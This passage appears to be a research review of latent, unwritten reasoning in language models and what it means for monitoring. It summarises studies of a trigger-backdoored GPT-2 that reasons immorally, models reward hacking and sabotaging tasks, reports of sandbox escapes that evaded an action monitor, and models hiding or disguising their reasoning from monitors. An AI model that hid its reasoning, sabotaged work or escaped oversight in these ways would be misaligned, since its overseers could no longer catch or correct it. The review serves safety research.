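where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the predictions of the original run. A patch that restores those predictions scores 1, and one that does nothing scores 0. On ProsQA, the thoughts scored about zero. On GSM8K, patching all the thoughts together gave the strongest recovery in both Coconut and CODI.

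Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, stopped the latent reasoning after zero to five thoughts. On ProsQA and ProntoQA, Coconut and CODI almost always gave the same answer with no thoughts as with all six, while models with written chains needed 47% to 98% of their steps to reach their final answer. They also trained single models that could answer immediately, after a written chain, or after latent thoughts. With equal training data, Coconut's latent thoughts did not improve accuracy on the two logic tasks, and CODI's changed it by at most 0.4 points.

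The evidence is therefore against the claim that GPT-2 solves ProsQA by searching in its latent thoughts, but it doesn't rule out superposition in general. With twelve layers, GPT-2 can apparently solve these problems while it reads the question. Search would be easier to test for on problems that the model can't solve without latent thoughts, such as Gatmiry and colleagues' paired trees.

### Arithmetic steps in continuous thoughts

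On GSM8K the thoughts do matter, and many of them are readable. One problem is to work out how long someone spent on three 10-minute crosswords and eight 5-minute sudokus. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the logit lens to Coconut's thoughts, the top-ranked number was 30 at one position, 40 at a later one and 70 at the last.

To check this at scale, they took the ten most likely tokens at each thought and searched them for a complete known solution. The search works backwards from the answer and requires each number in a calculation to appear before its result. For problems that GPT-2 with Coconut answered correctly, the search found the reference solution 54% of the time. This rose to 65% when any of several valid solutions counted, and to 93% when the numbers could also come from the question. The other models mostly encode results but not the numbers that went into them. For these models,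 the search succeeded 65% to 71% of the time when it could use numbers from the question, and 8% to 17% when it could not. Solutions taken from other problems appeared at most 8% of the time, even with five chances each.

The search ignores operators because the thoughts rarely contain them. It would find 7, 35 and 29 for the marble problem but wouldn't show whether the model added or multiplied. It also needs a known solution, which an overseer wouldn't normally have.

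Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method takes the top number at each thought, lists the calculations that could have produced it, and tests each one by changing a number in the question. If a thought contains 35 because the model computed 7×5, changing five boxes to six should turn it into 42. With three such tests per step, they verified a full solution for 67% of GPT-2 Coconut's correct answers when every test had to succeed, and for 93% when one success was enough. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, so the lack of a verified solution is a sign that the answer may be wrong. They used 460 problems chosen to have distinct, single-token numbers. With Llama 3.2 1B, Coconut's rate was up to 49 points lower than with GPT-2.

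These tests show that a thought responds to the question as expected, but not that the answer depends on that particular thought. When *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* looked for intermediate results in GSM8K thoughts, the pause-token model had more of them than CODI, so intermediate results can evidently appear at extra positions without any feedback between those positions. Later thoughts were also much less likely than earlier ones to match the correspondingly numbered written step.

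The two papers' findings are compatible. An overseer can learn something from the readout about which numbers the model computed, whether or not feedback produced them, but a researcher needs the controls to attribute those numbers to the feedback.

### When CODI skips steps

School word problems don't reveal exactly which intermediate results a model needs. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer CODI model on a task where each result depends on the last:

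*s*ₜ = *s*ₜ₋₁*x*ₜ + 1 (mod 50)

The first state *s*₁ is the first input. With inputs 3, 4 and 20, the model has to compute 3×4+1 = 13, then 13×20+1 = 261, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 50.

The intermediate result, 13 in this example, was readable at all six thoughts, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. When the researchers blocked the answer's access to the start marker, the end marker and all but one of the thoughts, any one of the first four thoughts could restore most of the accuracy. Neither of the last two could, even though 13 was readable in both. The answer position read the final input, 20, directly from the question rather than through the thoughts.

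With three multiplications, the model held both intermediate results. With four to 31, only the last one or two intermediate results were readable. Giving the model from one to twenty thoughts didn't change this.

The model can often succeed without the earlier results because the task discards much of their information. For example, multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible values, so most of what came before no longer affects the answer. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 lose information this way, and a long problem has, on average, fewer than one step after the last such loss. When the modulus was a prime such as 41, no multiplier lost information, accuracy fell sharply, and the intermediate results were no longer readable. Liang and Pan found the same difference in a second task, where they could choose directly how many operations lost information.

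Thus a model can answer correctly without representing every step that a person would write. This is consistent with the full solutions that Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered, since most GSM8K problems have only a few steps, but it suggests that recovery would get harder on longer problems.

### Why some swaps change nothing

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) conclude that Coconut's thoughts are mostly placeholders. They trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then paired each MMLU question with the reasoning from another question. Accuracy fell to between 24% and 43% with written chains, but changed by at most 3.4 points with Coconut's thoughts.

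They also edited the states so that a probe no longer classified a harmful request as harmful. On the two Llama models, editing the written tokens changed the output as intended at least half the time, while editing the thoughts did so 5% of the time or less. On Qwen2.5 7B, the rates were close, at 11.9% for the written tokens and 9.6% for the thoughts.

The choice of task probably explains much of this. The models learned to use latent thoughts on ProntoQA, where Coconut doesn't need them, and MMLU mostly tests knowledge. A written chain from another question can also include the wrong option, which would explain why two models fell to about the 25% expected from guessing. The experiment shows that these models didn't use their thoughts on MMLU, but not that thoughts are placeholders in a model trained on arithmetic.

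A further experiment suggests that Coconut learns shortcuts. When option C was the correct answer in 75% of the training data, the model chose C in about 70% of its mistakes, up from about 30%. But Zhang, Tang and colleagues don't report results for a written-chain model trained for as long on the same biased data, so the latent thoughts may not be the cause of the shortcut.

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) concludes, in contrast, that latent thoughts are faithful, compressed versions of written steps. A simple linear map could closely approximate the hidden states of a written chain from the thoughts. Yet removing all the thoughts changed only 10.7% of answers, and replacing them with another problem's thoughts changed 2.5%, compared with 95% for written chains. Small edits aimed at the correct answer changed 21% to 24% of answers, which shows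 that thoughts can steer the model but not that it normally reasons with them. The resemblance to written steps is evidence that the thoughts contain similar information, but the removal and replacement results suggest that the model makes limited use of it.

### Decoding Huginn after each loop

Looped models give researchers a state to read after every loop. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for intermediate results in Huginn as it solved problems such as 2×3+1 in 16 loops without writing out its steps. The paper used the logit lens and a "coda lens", which first runs the state through Huginn's closing layers.

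The two lenses gave different readings of the same states. After the fourth core layer, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave digits. After the first core layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits, while the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". Someone using only one lens at one layer could easily conclude that the state was meaningless.

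Lu and colleagues then used the most readable layer for each lens and tracked 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly. If the model worked step by step, an intermediate result such as the 6 should have become readable before a final answer such as the 7. Both rose quickly in rank over the first few loops, but the final answer ranked higher from the start. At around the sixth loop, the order reversed on most problems. They do not explain the reversal.

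This is evidence against one calculation per loop, but not against hidden calculation in general. Each loop has four layers, so both operations might happen within one loop, and a single reading of that loop would not show their order. The problems are also simple, and Huginn got only 19% of the full set right. On GSM8K without written steps, its accuracy rose only from 3.1% with four loops to 4.9% with 32, so there may be little multi-step hidden reasoning to find.

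### The Jacobian lens

An early state may hold a concept in a form that the output layer can't read. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced for ordinary models, translates the state into the form it would have at a later layer. It uses

*J* = average of ∂*h*(later)/∂*h*(earlier)

which measures how a small change in the earlier state changes the later one, averaged over many texts. Multiplying a state by *J* and applying the output layer gives a list of words. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, adapted it to Huginn and the larger Ouro by treating every loop as a new set of layers.

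When Ouro was asked for the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the lens showed words such as "boots" and "footwear" in the first loop. In the second it showed "Italy", which isn't in the prompt and which remained readable through the fourth. For 47+38, "eighty" appeared at the end of the second loop, but the full answer settled only in the fourth. This looks more like step-by-step work than anything Lu and colleagues found in Huginn, though the evidence is only a few examples.

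Wang and Reid also tested whether the model uses the concepts. They replaced one concept with another, such as a different country, and checked whether the answer changed to match. It did in 38% of trials when they made the replacement in loops two to four, and in 21% when they made it in loop two alone, because later loops then partly restored the original concept from the context.

A test that deletes too little of a hidden state can miss the state's influence on the answer. In Ouro's second loop, deleting a single concept's direction never changed a correct answer, but deleting the ten directions that best described each state left only 14% of the answers correct. Deleting ten random directions did little harm.

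When Huginn was given a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" became readable in its hidden state by the second or third loop and stayed readable through all sixteen. Huginn needs the input it receives at each loop to keep the answer readable. When researchers cut off that input, the expected answer fell from a median rank of 11 to 2,749 within one loop and then to chance.

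The lens measures influence on later states that lead to the next token, so it can't distinguish an absent concept from one that the model holds but isn't using yet. It could miss a plan that affects only a much later action.

*J-CoT* (2026) builds readability into the design by passing weights on vocabulary items between reasoning cycles instead of an unconstrained hidden state. The paper reports that, on every benchmark, one version matched or beat the best latent method it tested. The vocabulary labels make the weights easier to inspect, but researchers would still have to change the weights to learn whether the model uses them as the labels suggest.

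### Whether variable loop counts keep states close to words

The logit lens, used without any translation, finds Huginn's actual next token at 15% to 25% of positions throughout the loops. For Ouro, the rate is 64% to 71% at the end of each loop, where the training loss applies, but only 1% to 7% in the middle of a loop. For an ordinary Qwen model, it is below 9% in the middle layers.

Wang and Reid suggest that Huginn's random loop counts explain this. During training, the model could stop after any number of loops, so the state always had to be usable by the output layer.

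Training with random loop counts may partly explain why Huginn's intermediate states are readable. But readability is about the same from the third loop onwards, and the sampling rule gives four loops or fewer in only about 0.1% of draws and eight or fewer in about 1.5%. Training therefore almost never produced output directly from the earliest of these states. More likely, the state settles quickly, so early states resemble the later ones that training did prepare for output. Random loop counts may encourage this settling, but repeating the same core and re-injecting the input may too. Nobody has compared two otherwise identical models with fixed and random counts.

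The effect is also weak. The logit lens gives the correct next token an average probability of only 0.02 to 0.045 inside Huginn's loops, compared with 0.47 at the end. A state can also be used to predict the next word without revealing the steps behind that word. Lu and colleagues tested the same model on arithmetic and found that, in the early loops, the final answer was easier to read than the intermediate result.

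### Detecting misaligned reasoning

An overseer may only need to know whether hidden reasoning is harmful, which doesn't require translating it in full. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, trained GPT-2 with Coconut's method on 10,000 social situations, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. Two trigger tokens controlled the model's behaviour. The "arming" trigger was paired with immoral reasoning, and the "release" trigger allowed an immoral action only when the arming trigger was also present.

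| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Moral actions in testing |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | 94.2% |
| Arming | Immoral | 91.7% |
| Release | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | 12.4% |

The hard case is the second row, where the model behaves well although it has learned to reason immorally. Ramjee trained a separate probe for each of six thoughts to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger. Ramjee then tested whether the probes could distinguish prompts with only the arming trigger from prompts with no trigger, where the model's actions are almost the same. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

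| Accuracy | Thought 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair used in training | 97.2% | 96.8% | 95.1% | 93.4% | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| New pair | 89.4% | 84.7% | 78.3% | 71.2% | 64.8% | 58.3% |

Ramjee concludes that the model plans harm in its early thoughts and then suppresses it. But in both pairs, the prompts differ only in the arming trigger. A probe that detected traces of this token, and nothing about morality, could produce the same results, including the decline as the traces fade. Testing a third trigger with no link to immoral reasoning would help separate the two explanations.

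Even if the probes detect immoral reasoning, 89.4% accuracy is too low for detecting rare events. If one run in a thousand were armed and the probes were equally accurate on armed and unarmed runs, more than 99% of the alarms would be false. Developers would also need examples of the misalignment they want to detect, and Ramjee had these only because the triggers created them.

### Turning activations into text

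Natural language autoencoders use ordinary language to describe a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The method doesn't need a list of things to look for. An autoencoder compresses its input and tries to rebuild it from the compressed version. Here the compressed version is text, so training can reward descriptions that preserve information about the activation, without human-written explanations to copy. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents the method as an advance over earlier tools, whose output researchers still had to interpret.

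For the marble problem, a description might read "has found seven marbles per box and is about to multiply", which would include the operator that the logit lens usually misses. A description can contain false details and still help to rebuild the state. Even an accurate description shows only what the state contains, so researchers would still have to change the state to find out whether the model uses that information. Anthropic demonstrated the method on Claude, and a developer would presumably have to train a new autoencoder to read the states of a model like Coconut or Huginn.

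## What overseers lose when reasoning is not written

Anyone can read a written chain of thought, but to use a hidden state as evidence, an overseer needs a lens, probe or decoder to read it and a further test of whether the model relies on it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) that overseers audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. The monitor is typically another AI model that reviews an agent's actions and written reasoning.

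Two tests listed in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) suggest how much a written chain of thought helps a monitor detect sabotage. With its alarm threshold set to allow 1.5% false alarms, GPT-5.5 as the monitor caught 56% of the sabotage when it saw only the agent's actions, and 99% when it also saw the agent's chain of thought. The difference would be smaller for an agent that kept its plans out of its chain of thought.

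### Why written reasoning is informative

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that a model has to write down some of its reasoning on hard tasks, because the text is its working memory. If a task has more dependent steps than the model can perform in one forward pass, it must write down some intermediate results.

This alone doesn't guarantee that people can understand those results, since a model could in principle use "red" to mean "multiply by five". Korbak and colleagues argue that a model tends to use words as people do because it learned in pretraining to predict text that people wrote.

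Models also write down reasoning that they could do silently. Some have written phrases such as "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their reward. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this propensity to think out loud from the necessity of doing so, and say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far depends on each.

Latent reasoning removes a model's need to write out its reasoning, though the tendency to do so may survive for a time. A model with continuous thoughts could still write down a plan to cheat, but it could also work out the plan without writing any of it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects such models to lose the tendency more easily, because ordinary training already puts some pressure on models not to show bad intentions.

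How much the loss of written reasoning matters depends on how much reasoning the worst actions need. Korbak and colleagues think that sabotage, or a model copying itself out of its developer's control, probably requires planning. Other harms may not, especially once people routinely trust models with high-stakes tasks. For example, an agent with access to a company's bank account could misuse it without a long plan.

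### An imperfect record

Korbak and colleagues cite four earlier studies as evidence that written reasoning represents only part of how a model reaches its answer. In the tests by Dilgren and Wiegreffe described earlier, small models on logic problems sometimes reached their final answer after 47% of their written steps, and the rest did not change it. The text can still affect the answer. Accuracy fell sharply when Zhang, Tang and colleagues gave models a written chain from a different question.

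Training can make a written chain of thought a worse record of a model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so nothing in the reward keeps the reasoning text readable. Rewarding short or inoffensive reasoning may teach a model to leave things out. Even training that scores only the final output can affect the written reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

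Researchers can check for hidden codes by paraphrasing a model's written reasoning. If the model stores information in its exact choice of words, a paraphrase should destroy that information and lower accuracy. Redwood Research reports that rewording can moderately harm performance, but sometimes for reasons other than a hidden code, such as the loss of hedging words. In a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, training a base model on paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as training it on the original, which suggests that little of the useful content was in the exact wording.

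Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties needed for monitoring are weakening. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise reports that Astra includes incriminating information in its reasoning less often than its predecessor.

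Overseers who can't read a model's reasoning mainly lose a way to catch misconduct, because written reasoning is much less useful for ruling it out. A written plan to cheat is strong evidence of misconduct, but a harmless-looking chain of thought proves little, since the model may have done the harmful part of its reasoning without writing it down.

Without written reasoning, overseers have to rely more on monitoring actions, which is also getting harder. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes refusals, which made up 64% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed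 the most complex actions.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much unwritten reasoning a model's design allows. They treat the model's whole computation, from the prompt to the last word, as a circuit of simple operations with at most two inputs each, and mark the points that people can read, such as written tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path in the circuit that passes through no marked point.

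Many circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size. Without a size limit, a lookup table of every possible input and output would make any model look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally impractical for a large model, so published figures, such as 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, are upper bounds taken from circuits that researchers can write down.

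The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a given point in the computation alone, or whether training made that point imitate human text. They count soft tokens as readable, partly because models mostly follow a single word in each mixture. They leave open whether continuous thoughts are readable, but assume in their calculations that they are not.

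Redwood Research's 2026 version sets a stricter rule. A token breaks the hidden path only if its meaning comes from pretraining on material that people can understand, which includes code and images as well as prose. This has several consequences:

- The model can't add new symbols, mixtures or hidden states to what it passes on. This rules out Coconut, Soft Thinking and the invented vocabulary of Abstract Chain-of-Thought.
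- Developers can't train the model to use words as a code for something else. A system that turned its hidden states into text and back at every step might look readable, but its words would be packaging for the states.
- Training can't trace errors back through the token as if it were a continuous value, as Coconut's training does with its thoughts.

Redwood Research allows ordinary reinforcement learning, even if the reasoning ends up garbled, because it wants a number that a developer can calculate before training from only the design and the planned training method.

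### A worked case

For a standard transformer, Redwood Research's version comes to approximately

layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context⌉ + 17)

Width is the length of a hidden state, context is the maximum number of tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The logarithms come from adding many numbers in pairs. The 17 includes 7 for attention heads of size 128, 2 for a feed-forward network four times as wide as the hidden state, and 8 for smaller operations.

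In a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, the base-2 logarithms of the width and context are 13 and 17. Each layer contributes 4×13 + 17 + 17 = 86, for a total of 60 × 86 = 5,160. Doubling the context adds only 60 to the total, and doubling the width adds 240.

The next table applies Redwood Research's rule to different ways of using this model. It leaves out the final pass that turns the last hidden step into an answer.

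| Method | Passes between readable tokens | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of any length | 1 | 5,160 |
| Stepwise internalisation | 1 | 5,160 |
| Two loops of the whole stack | 2 | 10,320 |
| 128 invented symbols | 128 | 660,480 |
| 1,000 continuous thoughts | 1,000 | 5,160,000 |
| 1,000 soft tokens | 1,000 | 5,160,000 |
| 1,000 written words, with the hidden state fed back each time | 1,000 | 5,160,000 |

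The last row describes designs such as the full-bandwidth transformer, whose hidden path bypasses the readable words. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would disagree about the soft tokens and put their depth at roughly that of one pass.

A second loop is a large change by the standards of ordinary transformers, though a small one compared with a thousand continuous thoughts. Redwood Research finds that depth in open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year and developers put half of that growth (on a logarithmic scale) into parameters, depth grows about 1.22-fold (5^(1/8)) per year. At that rate, matching the doubling from a second loop would take three to four years.

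### What depth misses

Stepwise internalisation leaves an overseer with less of the reasoning to read, but it does not extend the longest calculation the model could hide, because the model still has the same layers and vocabulary. Depth measures how much reasoning a model could hide, and a model may use very little of that capacity or nearly all of it.

The measure also doesn't capture whether the text stays readable. A model whose reasoning has become unreadable after heavy reinforcement learning has the same depth as one that writes clear English. Redwood Research considered requiring the text to stay readable, but worried that developers would then train models to produce neat English that no longer reflected the models' reasoning.

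Some long paths are harmless. For example, about 12,200 steps of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth come from repeated normalisations that each take in only 16 numbers and contain no learned parameters. Redwood Research calls this a flaw in its definition of depth.

Depth is also a poor measure of how much work a system does in parallel. Many copies of a model exchanging hidden states would be more worrying than one copy with the same depth, so Redwood Research suggests also tracking the total computation in any group of models that communicate without readable text.

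Comparisons between models need to use the same counting rules throughout, because the two versions give different figures. Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 4,490 by Brown-Cohen and colleagues' count and 1,954 by Redwood Research's, mainly because Redwood Research lets one operation do more.

### Time horizons without written reasoning

Researchers can also test what models can do without writing any reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), Ward, Gould and colleagues gave 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, questions from 43 benchmarks covering areas such as mathematics, coding and tool use. They used instructions and output limits to make the models answer immediately.

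The researchers estimated how long each question takes a person with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some times came from existing data and some from small trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest. For each model they then fitted a curve of the form

*P*(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*a* ln *t* + *b*)))

where *t* is the human time and *a* is negative, since longer tasks are harder. The no-chain-of-thought time horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%, which is exp(−*b*/*a*).

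GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Across all models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with an interval of 167 to 691 days. The evaluation organisation METR had earlier found that it doubled every 182 days on software tasks where models could write out their reasoning. Ward and colleagues say the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the later progress came from written reasoning.

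Another measure of difficulty, which doesn't rely on human times, is the fewest reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve each question. By this measure, GPT-5.5 can solve questions without written reasoning that take o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and the figure doubles every 437 days.

Some benchmarks include factual recall, so part of the measured ability is memory rather than reasoning. The measurements may also understate what models can do, because answering immediately is unfamiliar to models trained to reason at length, and a model might do more if it could hide reasoning in harmless-looking text. The horizon shows only what a model could do without showing its reasoning, and Ward and colleagues don't claim that current models hide theirs.

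They judge that three minutes might be enough to decide whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not to plan a long deception. Their trend reaches about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, when they expect hidden reasoning to allow much more subversion.

Horizons can grow without a large increase in depth. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reasoning without written steps improves when a base model predicts text better, and with some changes to the architecture. Calculating a model's depth before training therefore doesn't replace testing the finished model.

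### The estimate for GPT-6 Astra

Astra scored too high for the method to give a clear result. Members of the same group tested Astra on 37 of the benchmarks in September 2026, and it scored at least 98% on ten of them. It scored 77% on competition mathematics, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5, and 92% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5.

On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fitted curve gives a 50% horizon of 2.5 hours but an 80% horizon of one minute. The slope *a* is −0.276, so a task has to be about 150 times shorter for the success rate to rise from 50% to 80%. Because the curve is so flat, small changes in accuracy move the 50% horizon a long way.

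The suite also has too few long tasks to show where Astra begins to fail, so the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would solve none of them. The estimated horizon fell to about 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to 1 hour. Overall, they judge the horizon to be 15 to 40 minutes.

The number of imaginary benchmarks strongly affects the result. In this table, the shortest imaginary tasks take two hours, and the estimates are medians over resamples of the data.

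| Imaginary benchmarks | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| 1 | 1.1 hours | 9 minutes to 219 hours |
| 3 | 39 minutes | 9 minutes to 4.9 hours |
| 10 | 21 minutes | 8 to 57 minutes |
| 20 | 16 minutes | 7 to 37 minutes |

The lower end of the range hardly moves, while the upper end comes almost entirely from the assumption. A commenter on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* made this objection and added that a 60% success rate on tasks of two to four hours would not be surprising. The commenter preferred to say only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes. The data support that cautious claim better than they support any single figure.

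Even the lower end of the estimate is somewhat uncertain. All 37 benchmarks are public, so Astra may have seen some of the questions in training, and a remembered answer looks the same as a fast calculation. The estimate doesn't correct for this. Ward and colleagues keep their own datasets private to reduce the problem in future tests. Unlike GPT-5.5, Astra also received a new prompt that helped it answer without reasoning, so some of the improvement may come from the prompt.

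AISI's tests used only mathematics and had similar results. Without writing out its reasoning, Astra solved problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems that take such a student at most about 6 minutes. If the true figure for Astra is between 15 and 40 minutes, it reached in 2026 roughly the level expected for 2030 from the earlier trend, though one model is too little evidence to estimate a new doubling time.

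Appending the numbers from 1 to 500 to the question as filler improved Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics by 12.4 points, although filler adds almost no computational depth.

A model working on a long task can do some hidden reasoning before each token it writes. In an ordinary transformer, the written tokens between these stretches of reasoning make it hard for the model to join them into one long hidden plan. With continuous thoughts or a fed-back hidden state, each stretch could continue directly from the last.

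## GPT-6 Astra and the dispute over recurrent depth

At the start of September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built its new model, GPT-6 Astra, with recurrent depth. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI denies that recurrent depth is the cause, and the public evidence doesn't establish whether it is.

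### What OpenAI has said about the design

Kahn (2026) writes in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …* that OpenAI used looping for only part of the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded on X on 2 September to The Information's report. According to Kahn, Pachocki and several colleagues said that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. This implies that Astra does loop, but the wording is Kahn's and doesn't specify how many layers repeat or how often. Pachocki promised more detail later.

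Pachocki also wrote that the depth of the computation graph was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no layer count, so outsiders can't turn this limit into a number. Under the limit, Astra could still run a stack as deep as GPT-4's twice, or a few layers many times, but not a stack of that size 32 times. If the limit covers everything between one written token and the next, it also rules out long runs of continuous thoughts.

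A model without looping could be twice as deep as GPT-4 by now. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half years before Astra, and depth would double in that time at the 1.22-fold yearly growth projected earlier from Redwood Research's figures.

Some of the early coverage misdescribed the method. Ouro-Thinking and Astra both write long chains of thought, although Kahn says a looped model's only output in natural language is its final answer. Raschka suggests that The Information may have misunderstood looping or meant some other technique, since reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress a visible chain of thought. The controlled comparisons described earlier also found much smaller savings in computation than the 50% to 90% Kahn cites, or none, because running a repeated layer takes as much computation as running a new one.

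### Monitorability under ordinary conditions

For Astra's system card, OpenAI had a monitor, itself a GPT-5.6 Sol model, look at records of each model's work and answer a question about it. The question might be whether a hint had influenced an answer, or whether the model had cheated on a coding task. The score is based on

true positive rate × true negative rate

so a monitor that catches 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

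The monitor did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most chain lengths when given only the written chain of thought, and generally did worse when given everything. It did better on Astra when given only actions and final answers. Part of that improvement is real, because in two tests Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. In a sabotage test, though, Astra scored better only because it was worse at hiding what it had done.

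Most of the gap in written reasoning arises because Astra writes shorter chains, more of which are empty or nearly empty. In three tests, including the sabotage test and one that tempts models to cheat on impossible coding tasks, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length. It remained in two others because a change to the task shifted Astra's answers while its written reasoning gave a justification that appeared unrelated to the change. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to write openly that it was bypassing a constraint, whereas Astra often described the same kind of workaround as normal code organisation.

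Users of a reasoning model usually set its effort level, not the number of tokens it writes. At medium effort, Astra wrote much shorter chains of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and scored lower on almost every test. Comparing the two models at equal length therefore understates what an overseer loses in practice.

In its own tests for the card, AISI found that Astra reasons in a compressed style that people can generally follow, but with more phrases of unclear meaning than in earlier models. Outside monitors may get even less information because they often have to rely on summaries of the reasoning, up to 80% of which were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks. When OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to avoid detection, Astra succeeded more often, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

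OpenAI released Astra despite these results because it judged the model to be better behaved. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that is harder to monitor would also attract fewer flags, which weakens this evidence. But the serious category covers actions such as deleting data without approval, which a monitor can detect without reading the model's reasoning, so the drop probably reflects better behaviour, at least in part.

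### Whether looping caused the decline

In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain the rise in Astra's controllability, which is its ability to follow instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. OpenAI's denial doesn't cover Astra's use of shorter chains of thought or its ability to solve problems without written reasoning, which are the changes that extra depth would be expected to produce. OpenAI also found that controllability rose along with the ability to work without written reasoning, so the two may share a cause.

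Pachocki made a broader claim on X, that monitoring may get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions. This blurs its rule against training on the reasoning itself.
- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
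- Better pretraining lets models do more without writing any reasoning.

Pachocki also advised on the OpenAI study by Wang, Low and colleagues, published two months later. They link rising controllability to reinforcement learning and to training on model-generated text. This fits Astra, whose controllability rose especially during reinforcement learning. They also link better unwritten reasoning to lower perplexity in the base model and to some changes to the architecture. Pachocki's list includes the lower perplexity but not the architectural changes. The study makes it plausible that looping contributed to Astra's unwritten ability, but a general finding of this kind doesn't establish how much.

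The two causes are also hard to separate. Looping can itself lower perplexity, so some of what Pachocki calls better pretraining could come from looping.

Raschka accepts that a model with more recurrent passes may need to write fewer reasoning tokens, but argues that a larger ordinary model would too, as in the step up from GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-5.6 Sol. Redwood Research considers the public evidence consistent with added depth having contributed. These positions are closer than they seem because larger models usually have more layers. If larger models write less partly because they are deeper, then depth matters whether it comes from loops or new layers.

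Astra's scores provide some evidence for recurrent depth. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports large gains on tasks that need serial reasoning, such as puzzles and lookups that follow several links. Small looped models gain most on these tasks. However, a larger or better-trained ordinary model could improve on them too, and earlier models may already have done well on tests of recall, leaving less room for improvement there.

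The equal-length comparison also doesn't rule out that looping makes a model harder to monitor. If it does, it most likely does so by making some written steps unnecessary, which shortens the chain. Comparing only chains of equal length would then remove most of that effect.

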